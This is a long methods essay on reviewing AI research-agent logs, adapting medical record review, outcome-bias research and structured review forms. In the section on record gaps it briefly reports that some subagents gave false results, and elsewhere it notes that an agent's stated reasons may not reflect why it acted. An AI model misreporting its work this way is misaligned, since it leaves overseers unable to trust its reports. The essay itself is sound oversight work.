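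Another look was worthwhile in 279 of the 883 replayed cases where the agent took one, and settling was right in 918 of the 979 where it settled. Because the agent settled far more often than it looked again, its rare mistakes in settling added up. If the replayed cases were typical, it took about 360 worthwhile looks in all and skipped about 480. An auditor who checked only the extra looks would have concluded that the agent looked too often, and would have missed that it skipped more than half of the looks it needed.

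Research logs are harder to divide up this way. The image agent had to record a choice at every step, but a research agent that never thinks of a control experiment leaves no entry to sample. Omissions like this are often serious. In the Harvard data, the physicians attributed 75% of injuries from wrong or late diagnosis to negligence, compared with 28% of all injuries. Reviewers could read a few runs in full and sample decision points from the rest. They could also add checkpoints at fixed times, say every twelve hours, and ask at each one what the agent should have been doing.

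### Language models as the first reader

In medicine, language models have begun to take over chart screening from nurses. *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes using gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, to search the notes of 5,299 surgical patients for wound infections. The model flagged all 146 infections that staff had already found by the usual method. It also flagged 1,576 patients without an infection, a specificity of 69.4%, so only 8.5% of its flags were correct. Screening with the model first would have reduced the charts staff had to read from 5,299 to 1,722.

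The perfect sensitivity was measured only against infections the staff had found. Other software had already chosen which charts they read, so an infection that software missed could not count against the model. Many of the false alarms came from words often associated with infection, such as "discharge", even where the note described the discharge as bloody or clear.

Most flags are wrong when the fault is rare, even if the screener is good. The review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* reports a comparison in which language models had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but only about 15% of their flags were right. Those figures are consistent if about 1% of the encounters involved the harm being screened for. Bad decisions in research runs are probably much more common. If 48 of the 200 runs in the worked example were faulty,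 a screener as accurate as the one Miranti and colleagues tested would flag about 95 runs and be right about half the time. Checking all of those would leave the experts no time for the unflagged runs.

Those accuracy figures may not hold for other records. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tested several commercial models on 288 emergency visits and found them about equally good at telling missed diagnoses from sound ones. They differed in how readily they answered yes, so the choice of model changes how many cases a human has to read. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of notes that were identical except that one contained an erroneous sentence. Some models tended to give both notes the same answer, and a model could lean towards yes in one language and no in another. Anyone screening logs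 can run a similar test by planting a fault in a copy of a sound log and checking whether the screener can tell the two apart.

Results on planted faults can overstate how well a reviewer will do on real records, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied language models that check clinical notes for errors. On wrong statements, one model scored 0.94 when the researchers had made up the errors and 0.83 when physicians had written them. When the researchers moved from test pairs to real notes, the model caught more omissions but also raised many more false alarms at the same settings, so they had to reset the threshold. As the title suggests, such models are better at checking what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks, which is a worrying weakness in a model that reads research logs.

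Human review is an imperfect standard too. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of notes and the company's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. Some of the extra errors may be false alarms, and the company had an interest in the result. But if clinicians do miss that many errors, some of a screener's apparent false alarms are real errors.

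Models can also help the second reader. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026), reviewers searched charts for skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy. With a model's help, agreement between them (kappa) rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the time per chart fell by about half. Their accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.88 on F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The rise in accuracy matters because reviewers who see the same suggestions would agree more even if the suggestions were wrong. Research decisions have no answer key for checking accuracy, so it is safer for experts to judge them before seeing the model's flags.

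### What the record leaves out

Charts record only part of what happened. Brennan and colleagues point out that some patients who died may have asked for limited care without anyone writing it down, and a physician who reads such a chart years later could mistake the limited care for neglect.

Such gaps can rarely be measured, because nobody recorded the visit. AI scribes, programs that write a doctor's note from the conversation with the patient, do leave a transcript to compare with. *One note in three* checked notes from three such products against transcripts and found faults in about a third of them. That share depends on the standard, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment on real notes in which changing the standard moved the share with something worth reporting from 27.8% to 96.5%.

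A research run leaves both kinds of record. The tool calls and their outputs are like the transcript, while the agent's diary, summaries and finished paper are like the doctor's note. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, some subagents reported false results that would have been hard to spot from the reports alone. Whoever prepares a case should take the numbers from the outputs and use the agent's summaries only to show what the agent believed.

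### How far to trust stated reasons

An agent's log often records why the agent did something, which is an apparent advantage over medical charts. But the model generates that explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, so a plausible reason may not be the one that led to the action. For example, an agent may write that it dropped a hypothesis because the evidence was weak, when it would have dropped it anyway after a long string of errors.

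The image-search study shows one way an agent's own account can mislead. At each decision, the agent recorded what it was still unsure of and whether it should look again. Fewer than a third of the replayed second looks were worthwhile. Chen and colleagues argue that a model's confidence reflects what it currently believes and can't show what another observation would change. This is evidence about how good the agent's judgement was, but it doesn't establish whether the agent reported its reasons honestly.

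Reviewers can partly test the reason an agent gives for a decision by checking whether it had the evidence it cites and whether it acted on the same reason elsewhere in the run. If an agent drops one hypothesis because "30 examples are too few to tell" and accepts another on 20, the number of examples probably wasn't why it dropped the first. A stronger test is to restart the agent several times from the same point with the cited evidence changed, and see whether its choice changes. This is easy when the evidence is a fixed image, but for a research agent it requires a saved copy of its files and the text it had in view, so whoever runs the agent has to plan for it beforehand.

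Reviewers also need to keep an agent's stated reason separate from its choice, because a well-argued paragraph can make a poor test look sensible, and an agent can explain a sound choice badly.

### The review packet

Few experts will read a whole log to judge one decision, so someone has to extract what they need. For each decision, Chen and colleagues kept the evidence gathered so far, the current answer, the remaining doubts and the proposed next step. A research decision needs a fuller record, and the table gives an example from the agent that gave up its main claim within ten hours.

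| Item | For the dropped claim | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The research question and the instructions the agent received | The agent may have lost sight of an instruction when the software condensed its earlier text |
| Budget | At least 110 of 120 hours left, and what remained of the $3,000 | The total budget alone hides how much the agent could still afford |
| What was known | The early test, its size, its result and the code behind it | The agent's summary may differ from the output |
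| Options open | A larger test, different training data, another hypothesis from the plan | The log lists only the options the agent thought of |
| Stated reason | The agent's own words, after the facts | It may sway the reviewer before he or she has looked at the evidence |

The packet ends at the decision, because knowing the result affects how reviewers judge the decision. Each item should cite its place in the log so that a reviewer can check it, just as *One note in three* gives supporting quotations for every finding.

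The options are the hardest part to prepare. If the packet lists only the options the agent considered, a reviewer can't easily see that it overlooked something. If a specialist adds every option they can think of, the agent may look careless for not trying things that few researchers would have tried. A workable rule is to add only options that a competent researcher could have thought of and had the budget to try at that point, and to mark them as additions.

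Deciding what to leave out of a packet takes judgement, and a preparer who thinks the agent was wrong may unknowingly pick evidence that supports that view. To check for this, the organiser can take a handful of cases and have two people prepare packets separately, or give one reviewer the packet and another the full log. If reviewers given different material reach verdicts that differ more than those of two reviewers given the same packet, a packet is probably missing something important.

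## Whether reviewers should know how things turned out

A reviewer judging a choice an agent made partway through a run can read further down the log and see how it turned out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment, and later researchers have run similar experiments with patient records and investments.

### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), students read short descriptions of events they knew little about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing the result. Four other groups read the same text with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group, so three groups read a false ending.

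| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate by readers who were given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which gave 24 such comparisons. In every one, readers who knew an ending gave it a higher probability than readers who didn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an ending had seemed beforehand, the more knowing it raised the odds readers gave it.

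The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the text was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, readers without an ending rated this fact's relevance at 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a log reviewer who knows that a claim the agent dropped was true may give great weight to one promising run that looked like noise at the time.

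Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know a result to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Fischhoff's second experiment showed how hard it is to set aside. He gave students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points too high on average, and the small improvement on 10.8 could have been chance. A third group, who had to guess what students without the ending would say, were 8.7 points too high. Log reviewers face much the same task as this third group, because they have to work out how things looked to someone who did not know the result.

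The effect does not appear every time. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failed ones. Results with physicians also vary. In one experiment, some physicians diagnosed a patient from a case history, while others read the same history with an opening sentence that named the disease. Naming the disease made physicians two to three times as likely to agree with the diagnosis, but only for the two diagnoses that uninformed physicians had thought least likely. Together with Fischhoff's finding about unlikely endings, this suggests that surprising results distort reviews most. A hypothesis that an agent dropped and later became a major discovery would be an extreme case.

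### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias affects judgments of how likely a result was, while outcome bias affects judgments of how good the decision was. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making* that the two can combine when a reviewer decides after the fact that the result was predictable, then blames the decision-maker for failing to predict it. Hugh and Dekker warn that the law's vague definition of negligence leaves judgments about doctors open to both biases.

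To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told readers the odds, as in the bypass case. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70.

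The students rated both versions of each case, which were spaced apart in the questionnaire. They gave the two versions equal ratings 46% of the time, rated the success higher 44% of the time and rated the failure higher 9% of the time. Many said that they remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the bias.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven had still rated successes higher, by a statistically significant margin. Four of the eight said they had not considered the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

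In a later, stricter experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician did not perform the operation and knew nothing more than they did. They discarded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. On a scale from −30 to 30, the remaining ratings were still 2.9 points higher for successes. The difference was 3.5 to 5 points in an earlier experiment without these precautions.

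Ratings also depend on how the rejected option would have turned out. When a man took a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300, students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A reviewer who learns that a dropped hypothesis was true is in a similar position.

Outcome bias can even lead people to favor the worse decision. In the last experiment, another student chose which of two decks to draw a card from, and a red card won $20 for both the student and the participant. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown share of red cards. The student drew from the unknown deck first, then switched. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it, so switching made more sense after a loss than after a win. But after two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After two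 losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### Doctors judging doctors

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether experts do the same in their own field. They took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the versions into sets, and 112 practising anaesthesiologists judged whether the care was appropriate. They were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was permanent.

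The cases were altered in both directions, so each appeared with both endings and identical care. Differences in care therefore can't explain why reviewers were harsher on permanent injuries. In real records, permanent injuries may follow worse care more often, so a harsher reviewer could be right.

The finding also casts doubt on earlier reviews. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the cases came from a study of malpractice claims that relied on independent reviewers to identify substandard care. Those reviewers knew how badly each patient had fared. The physicians who judged negligence in the Harvard study knew this too, so its rate of negligence among serious injuries may be too high.

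Later results are more mixed. In *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality*, Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) invited 93 clinicians to score the care in three fictional cases on a five-point scale like those that British hospitals use. The paper uses the term "hindsight bias", but it mostly measured outcome bias, because the clinicians were scoring the quality of care. St Emlyn's reports in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* that clinicians scored identical care much more harshly in some cases when the patient died, but not in a case of chest pain. Banham-Hall and Stevens worry that hospitals may tell families that an error killed a patient when it did not, and may overlook errors in the care of patients who survived.

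In another survey, which used real malpractice cases, about 330 physicians said whether they would have referred the patient to a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome barely affected their answers, but changing the symptoms affected them a good deal. The question may explain why the outcome mattered so little. Asking physicians what they would have done may lead them to think through the case, while asking them to grade a colleague may invite blame. This is only a guess, because the survey wasn't designed to compare the two questions.

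Experience may reduce outcome bias, but the evidence conflicts. Banham-Hall and Stevens found no effect of seniority. Liaw and colleagues had 181 doctors and medical students rate pairs of bets that differed mainly in the result, then added up the gaps between each person's ratings over three pairs. Students averaged 1.8 points of bias and senior hospital doctors 0.6. On medical decisions, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The three medical cases also involved different operations on different patients, so some of the apparent bias there may reflect real differences between the decisions.

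### Paying for luck

Investors reward their advisers for luck even when they know exactly what the advisers did. In a laboratory experiment in Tilburg, 67 students acted as investors. Each had 100 points, which another student, the adviser, invested for them over five rounds. The adviser could keep points safe or risk them on a gamble that gained 250% with probability one third and otherwise lost everything. The investor saw how many points the adviser had risked and could then pay a bonus of up to 100 points.

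Owners who saw the result first gave an average bonus of 28.8 points after a win and 10.5 after a loss. Owners who set the bonus before seeing the result gave an average of 18.7 points in rounds that turned out to be wins and 18.9 in those that turned out to be losses.

An owner who has just won may simply feel like sharing the money, so a second experiment removed the money. In it, 297 people online imagined that an adviser had invested for them, then rated their satisfaction with the decision and with its result in separate questions. Luck still changed their rating of the decision, and good luck had a larger effect than bad luck.

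In a third experiment, 162 investors first told their adviser which of five strategies they wanted. They were less satisfied with an adviser who followed the instruction and lost (0.6 on a scale where zero is neutral) than with one who ignored it and won (1.1). Hospitals mostly worry about blaming doctors for bad luck, but when grading research logs it is just as dangerous to praise an agent that made a poor choice and happened to find something.

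### What biased grades teach

If grades reflect luck, people who depend on them may start to choose differently. Another set of laboratory experiments tested this. Participants chose between a low-risk and a high-risk gamble for a client whose preference they knew, and the client then rated them from 1 to 7. When no money was attached to the ratings, participants followed the client's preference in 75.7% of choices, compared with 66.7% when nobody rated them.

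When pay depended on the ratings, clients' ratings varied more with the result than with whether the participant had followed their preference. The average rating was 4.7 when the participant had followed it and 4.3 otherwise, but 5.5 after an above-average result and 3.7 after a below-average one. In another version, clients also saw how their result ranked against those of other clients. Their ratings then depended even more on the result, and participants followed the client's preference in 56.5% of choices, compared with 76.1% without the ranking. Biased ratings explain only part of this fall, because the ranking also led participants to follow preferences less often when ratings did not affect pay and the ranking had not changed the ratings.

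*Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes a planned experiment and shows how a little outcome bias could lead people to reward the wrong choice. An agent chooses one of two lotteries for a principal, who may then pay the agent a bonus. What each lottery pays depends on which of three equally likely states occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
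| Better lottery | £19.98 | £10.76 | £1.54 |
| Worse lottery | £1.09 | £19.53 | £10.31 |

The better lottery offers the same three prizes as the worse one, with 45 pence added to each. But it pays less in two of the three states. In Loewenfeld's model, the principal judges the choice of the better lottery partly by what happened and partly by what was known beforehand:

score = λ × (difference in actual payoffs) + (1 − λ) × (difference in value beforehand)

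The principal pays the bonus if the score is zero or more, and λ is the weight on what happened. Suppose the principal values money in proportion to its amount. The better lottery's expected value is £0.45 higher than the worse one's, but it pays £8.77 less in states 2 and 3. In those states, the score for choosing it falls below zero once λ exceeds 0.45 / (0.45 + 8.77), or about 0.05. A principal who puts slightly more than 5% of the weight on the outcome will therefore reward the better choice one time in three and the worse choice two times in three.

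In an earlier experiment of this kind, Loewenfeld found that principals did create such perverse incentives, although they preferred the better lottery themselves. The agents foresaw this, yet most still chose the better lottery. Those who reasoned more strategically were more likely to choose the worse one when they expected to earn more from it. Loewenfeld concludes that the problem may matter most with sophisticated agents, such as fund managers. An AI agent may be affected even without foresight, because if a developer trains it on reviewers' grades, the training will reinforce whatever the reviewers rewarded, including luck.

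### When the result is evidence

Reviewers have good reasons to look at results, the simplest being that records have gaps. Suppose a log doesn't show whether an agent checked its data before dropping a claim. Suppose also that half of all agents check, and that 10% of claims dropped after a check turn out to be true, compared with 30% of those dropped without one. If the reviewer learns that the claim was true, the probability that the agent skipped the check rises from 50% to 75%, and if it was false, the probability falls to 44%.

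If the log shows that the agent checked, the result adds nothing on this point. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people who judge them. This could apply to a research agent whose stated reasons are unreliable, although its recorded code and outputs are harder to fake.

Results also become informative when similar choices repeat. In Fischhoff's example, a judge has seen four indistinguishable wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth such war, the judge can reasonably think a Gurkha victory more likely than before. A single surprising result can justify a large change in the judge's estimate when the situation is unfamiliar, but only a small one when it is familiar.

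Dropped claims are an example. Suppose, as before, that half of an agent's claims are true. If it drops 20 claims after tests with a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, about nine of them will be true, compared with two if the chance is 90%. To calculate that chance from the log, a reviewer has to assume how large real effects usually are, and may be wrong. Follow-up experiments on a batch of dropped claims would test that assumption.

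Reviewers who don't know the result may also miss a mistake. Suppose an agent discovers in hour 30 that its script has been reading only half of the data. A reviewer who reads the log only up to hour 10 would judge the agent's early test as if it had used all the data. The error counts against the agent only if an easy check in hour 10 would have exposed it.

Finally, reviewers need results to improve their own judgment. Fischhoff argues that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them have little reason to change their ideas. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls that he wanted to distinguish the bias from the learning that can come from knowing what happened. He says the work was inspired by the psychologist Paul Meehl's essay "Why I do not attend case conferences". A reviewer who never sees results avoids the bias, but never finds out if he or she has been wrong about small tests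 for years.

### What reduces the bias

The easiest remedy is to warn reviewers, but decades of research on hindsight bias suggest that warnings have little effect. Fischhoff's students knew they should ignore the ending, and most of Baron and Hershey's agreed that it was irrelevant, but it still biased their judgments. In the online investment experiment, asking about the decision and its result separately did not remove the bias either. So telling reviewers to disregard the outcome will probably fail if the form also shows it.

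Removing doubt about the decision itself works better. In *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* (Bachmann, 2018), people made investments, some with advice that settled which choice was best. The advice could remove the outcome bias from judgments of the decision, especially after bad results. But advised investors still reacted emotionally to losses, more strongly than the others, and were less willing to make the same choice again. Few research decisions have a provably best option, but some of the doubt about them is avoidable. A review packet can state how large an effect the test could have detected and what a larger test would have cost, so that the reviewer does not have to infer either from the result.

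Hospitals also try to steer reviewers with questions. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* recommends that the person who screens a case write specific questions about the process of care, such as whether the surgeon should have arranged a CT scan before operating. This advice comes from practice, and its effect has not been measured. The screener often knows the outcome and can pass on a suspicion through the question. For example, a reviewer who is asked "Should the agent have run a larger test before it dropped the claim?" can infer that someone thinks it should have, so it is safer to ask "What size of effect could this test have detected?"

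The most reliable remedy is to withhold the result from reviewers. In the Tilburg experiment, owners who set the bonus before they saw the result paid almost exactly the same for wins and losses. But withholding the result also deprives reviewers of the legitimate evidence it provides.

A reviewer can get both benefits by rating the decision before seeing the result and again afterwards. Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that the first rating may also keep the second close to it, since many students repeated an earlier answer they remembered. Liaw and colleagues suggest that senior doctors may show less bias because they are confident and seldom change an initial judgment, but such a reviewer might also ignore a result that ought to change the rating.

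### Cutting a log at the decision

A patient record is hard to cut off before the outcome because a single later note may summarise the whole stay. A research log is easier to cut because nearly every entry has a time stamp, but reviewers can still learn the result in several ways.

- The agent may have rewritten its diary, plan or summaries after the decision. The reviewer should see the files as they stood at that moment, which is possible if the agent saved versions of its work as it went.
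- File names, chart titles and the name of the run can give away the result. So can the title of the finished paper.
- If the organiser reviews only runs that ended badly, the reviewers can guess the ending. The organiser should include some runs that ended well and tell the reviewers so.
- One decision often reveals the result of another. A reviewer who judges a choice from the fortieth hour will learn what happened to the hypothesis from the tenth.

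Reading the log forwards is a simple solution to the last problem. The reviewer rates the decision from the tenth hour, locks the rating, and only then reads on to the next decision.

Cutting the log short doesn't help when reviewers have already answered the research question themselves, as the graders in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations had. Such reviewers are well placed to judge the finished paper, but someone who hasn't seen their results should rate the individual decisions.

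The organiser also has to decide what counts as the result. For a dropped hypothesis, it could be the agent's next experiment, a later full-scale test, or the verdict on the final paper. The verdict is the least useful because it depends on dozens of other choices. A full-scale test costs money, so the organiser might pay for it in only a few randomly chosen cases.

Before learning the outcome, the reviewer writes down the main reasons for and against the choice, rates it, and gives a probability that the dropped hypothesis would hold up in a full-scale test. Writing the reasons down early helps because Baron and Hershey found some evidence that knowing an outcome makes the arguments on its side seem more important. The probability records what the reviewer expected before hindsight could change it. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict the results of Nixon's 1972 trips to China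 and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

After learning the outcome, the reviewer rates the decision again. The reviewer must justify any change with an entry from before the cut or a check the agent could easily have made, not just with the outcome.

### One case from start to finish

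The agent that dropped its main claim within ten hours is a good test case. Its decision to drop the claim is real, but the ratings and later events are invented. The packet the reviewer gets for that claim ends at the decision.

The reviewer writes that the agent was right to test its riskiest assumption early, and that moving on saved time. But the test could have detected only a large effect, and at least 110 hours remained. The reviewer rates the choice to move on 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and gives a 40% chance that a full-scale test would find the effect.

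The organiser then reveals that a full-scale test did find it. The reviewer notices that an early run showed a slight effect and wants to lower the rating to 1. But that run was in the packet, and the reviewer had read it and not thought it worth mentioning, so the rule keeps the rating at 2. An outcome given a 40% chance is only mildly surprising, and the reviewer had already criticised the agent for taking a risk of this size.

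If the full-scale test instead found nothing, the reviewer may feel that the agent had good instincts and want to raise the rating to 4. Nothing in the log supports this either, since the agent would have dropped the claim after the same weak test even if the claim had been true.

The rest of the log could justify changing the rating. Suppose it shows that the early test used the wrong version of the trained model, and that the test's output in the eighth hour included that version's name. The agent could easily have noticed this before it dropped the claim. The reviewer lowers the rating to 1 and cites the entry. The change would be equally fair if the claim had turned out to be false.

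The organiser can measure the bias by comparing the two ratings over many cases. If unexplained changes average +0.3 after good results and −0.6 after bad ones, knowing the result widens the gap between these reviewers' ratings of good and bad outcomes by 0.9 points. The organiser should keep the unexplained changes out of the agent's score.

The forecasts can also be checked. If reviewers give each of 20 dropped claims a 40% chance of being true, about eight should turn out to be true. If 15 do, the reviewers were too pessimistic about claims of this kind, and probably too lenient with the agents that dropped them.

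## Designing the review form

After reading a log up to the decision, a reviewer has to write a verdict. For a long time, hospitals had physicians read the notes and write their opinion of the care on little more than a blank page. Hutchinson and colleagues recount that critics complained these opinions varied too much between reviewers and left room for bias. One physician might write about the drugs and another about a late diagnosis, so nobody could tell whether they would have disagreed about either.

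### From free opinion to set questions

Unstructured opinions also can't be used for counting. *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality Study 2 (PRISM) Medical Record Review Manual* (Hogan, 2014) traces systematic record review to California in the mid-1970s, when researchers had to estimate what no-fault insurance for hospital injuries would cost. Researchers in the Harvard study later developed the Californian forms further. But a form designed to find injuries is little help in judging the care of patients who were not injured.

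In 1989 Kahn, Rubenstein and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a form for what they called structured implicit review. They needed to judge care in general, because they wanted to know whether it had changed after Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, began paying hospitals a fixed sum per diagnosis. An item on a form of this kind might read "no appropriate nursing interventions carried out". Reviewers have to judge what was appropriate, but the item keeps them from overlooking the nursing.

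*A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* (Dharmar, Marcin and colleagues, 2007) adapted RAND's forms for children in emergency departments. Two specialists read the charts of 178 very sick children from four rural hospitals, spending about 15 minutes on each chart. They rated four parts of the physician's work, from gathering information to planning follow-up, and then the care as a whole, each from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 7 (extremely appropriate). Each child's score was the sum of the five ratings.

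When Dharmar and colleagues averaged the two reviewers' totals, the ICC was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the question about overall care alone, so the four detailed ratings added little reliability. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items on a form move together, was about 0.9 out of 1 for both reviewers, so each may largely have recorded one general impression five times.

The reviewers had no joint training and no instructions on what each grade meant. One gave the top grade to about 6% of the charts on each item, and the other gave it to between 12% and 36%, depending on the item. The charts of children whose treatment included a medication error scored slightly lower, as they should if the form measures quality, but the difference could have been chance.

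Forms like this one give the hospital a score but no reason for it. Hutchinson and colleagues wanted ward staff to learn from the reviews, so they kept the scores and had reviewers write comments justifying them.

### Structured Judgement Review

The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body for doctors, led the programme that turned this method into a national form called Structured Judgement Review. According to the College's *Mortality report shows hospitals are learning from deaths to improve patient care* (2019), all trusts that run English hospitals have had to review deaths since March 2017.

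The reviewer goes through the patient's stay in phases, which Patient Safety Learning's *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016) lists:

- admission and initial care, meaning the first 24 hours
- ongoing care
- care during a procedure
- care around an operation or procedure
- end-of-life or discharge care
- care overall

Reviewers skip phases that don't apply. Scoring each phase separately is useful because the quality of care can change during a stay. One of Hutchinson and colleagues' reviewers scored the care of a man with lung disease 4 out of 6 for admission, 4 for early treatment and 2 for later treatment. The early drugs were right, but nurses later withheld his tablets because they wrongly thought he wasn't allowed to swallow anything, and nobody stepped up his treatment until his breathing was failing. The reviewer scored his care 3 overall, and Hutchinson and colleagues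 thought 2 might have been fairer.

They also advise against averaging the ratings for the phases. In another case the reviewer judged the care excellent until moments before the patient died, and an average would have hidden what happened in those last moments.

In medical case review, the reviewer writes a short comment on each phase of care, which is meant to judge the care rather than describe it. The comment "No ABGs" records that staff took no blood gas sample but only implies that they should have. Across 117 deaths, 83% of comments stated a judgement explicitly, but only 61% did so where care got the lowest score, which is where plain criticism matters most. Some reviewers may have thought the failing was obvious, and others may have felt uncomfortable criticising very poor care. Similarly, if a log reviewer writes only "no control condition", readers can't tell whether the reviewer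 thinks the agent needed one.

Reviewers score each phase of care, and care overall, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Hutchinson and colleagues' earlier scale ran from 1 to 6 and defined every grade. Care that fell short of best practice in one significant area, with no potential to harm the patient, scored 3. If the same lapse could have harmed the patient, or did, it scored 1. Potential harm is a fair basis for grading a decision, but including actual harm brings the outcome into the grade.

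An overall score of 1 or 2 sends the case to a second review. Under Northampton General Hospital's *Monitoring Reviewing Investigating and Learning from Mortality Policy* (2017), a hospital-wide group reviews the case again and judges how avoidable the death was, from 1 (definitely avoidable) to 6 (definitely not avoidable). An avoidability score of 1 or 2 sends the case to the group that investigates harm, 3 or 4 sends it to the committee that oversees death reviews, and 5 or 6 closes it. Reviewers therefore judge avoidability only after a first reviewer has found the care poor.

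The policy reprints the College's guidance, which describes a review of cardiac arrests. Twelve patients' scores were low enough for a second review, and the second reviewers changed three of them. Rereading only the low-scoring cases can correct a harsh first reviewer but not a lenient one, because nobody rereads a case that scored 3. Northampton partly makes up for this by rechecking some deaths that its screeners passed, and by comparing scores when two departments have reviewed the same death. An organiser of log reviews could send a second reader every low-scoring log and a random tenth of the others. In Hogan's study, two reviewers read a tenth of all the records.

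The Royal College of Physicians has since adapted the form for reviews that hospitals ask it to carry out. The version in its *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024) replaces the phases with sections for the treatment plan, communication with colleagues, communication with the family and record keeping. It defines good practice as "A standard you would accept from yourself, your trainees and your institution". Reviewers can also answer that there is too little information to judge, which is useful for logs with missing entries. The first box is less suitable, because reviewers use it to summarise the case, including the outcome, before grading anything.

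### A form for missed diagnoses

Hardeep Singh and colleagues published the Revised Safer Dx Instrument in 2019 to help reviewers decide whether doctors missed an opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis. It is narrower than Structured Judgement Review, which covers a patient's whole stay. The reviewer rates 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Twelve concern parts of the diagnostic process, for example that the patient's history suggested another diagnosis which the doctors didn't consider, or that nobody acted on alarm symptoms. The thirteenth is the verdict that there was a missed opportunity.

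Several statements refer to the final diagnosis, so the reviewer has to know how the case ended. This makes hindsight bias more likely, though the statements direct the reviewer to information the doctors had. Log reviewers could use similar statements that don't refer to the outcome, such as "The results suggested an explanation that the agent did not consider" or "The agent did not act on a warning in its own output". These are especially useful for catching omissions.

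### Criteria against judgement

Hutchinson's group compared implicit review, which it called holistic, with criterion-based review in its 2010 study. Doctors, nurses and audit staff used the two methods on 684 sets of notes from nine hospitals. Among reviewers of the same profession, the ICC was 0.46 to 0.52 for holistic scores and 0.61 to 0.88 for criterion-based scores. When reviewers from different professions read the same notes, the ICC for overall care fell to 0.24 to 0.43.

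But the criteria revealed less. In the study's second part, which covered 20 hospitals, criteria scores were high almost everywhere, while the holistic scores differed more between hospitals. A list of tests and drugs also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, and many of the physicians' comments were about matters such as whether anyone had talked to the relatives.

Small lapses that add up are another problem for a checklist. In the 2013 analysis of deaths, reviewers had concerns about the management of 12 low-scoring patients, and a single main event explained the score in only one of these cases. Hogan's manual describes an 82-year-old woman on warfarin, which thins the blood. Her family doctor prescribed antibiotics that strengthened its effect. In hospital, she stayed on her usual warfarin dose for two days without a clotting test. When she bled, the preferred antidote wasn't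 available on the ward overnight, and she died. A reader can tick off the three lapses separately, but someone still has to judge their combined effect.

Holistic reviewers miss things too, especially outside their own specialty. At hospitals in Oxford, reviewers rated 96% of end-of-life care good or excellent. After the hospitals gave non-specialists written criteria for judging it, the figure fell to 68%, in line with other phases of care. Reviewers had probably been passing care they didn't know how to fault, though the care itself may have got worse. A machine-learning researcher reading a log from an unfamiliar subfield could miss faults in the same way, so a few criteria written by a specialist would help.

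A randomised trial would be a better test of the two methods. Imperial College London planned one, the *Avoidable Mortality Case Note Review Trial*, in which physicians and nurses were to assess the same records using both methods, but the trial registry lists its status as unknown.

### Five answers or a percentage

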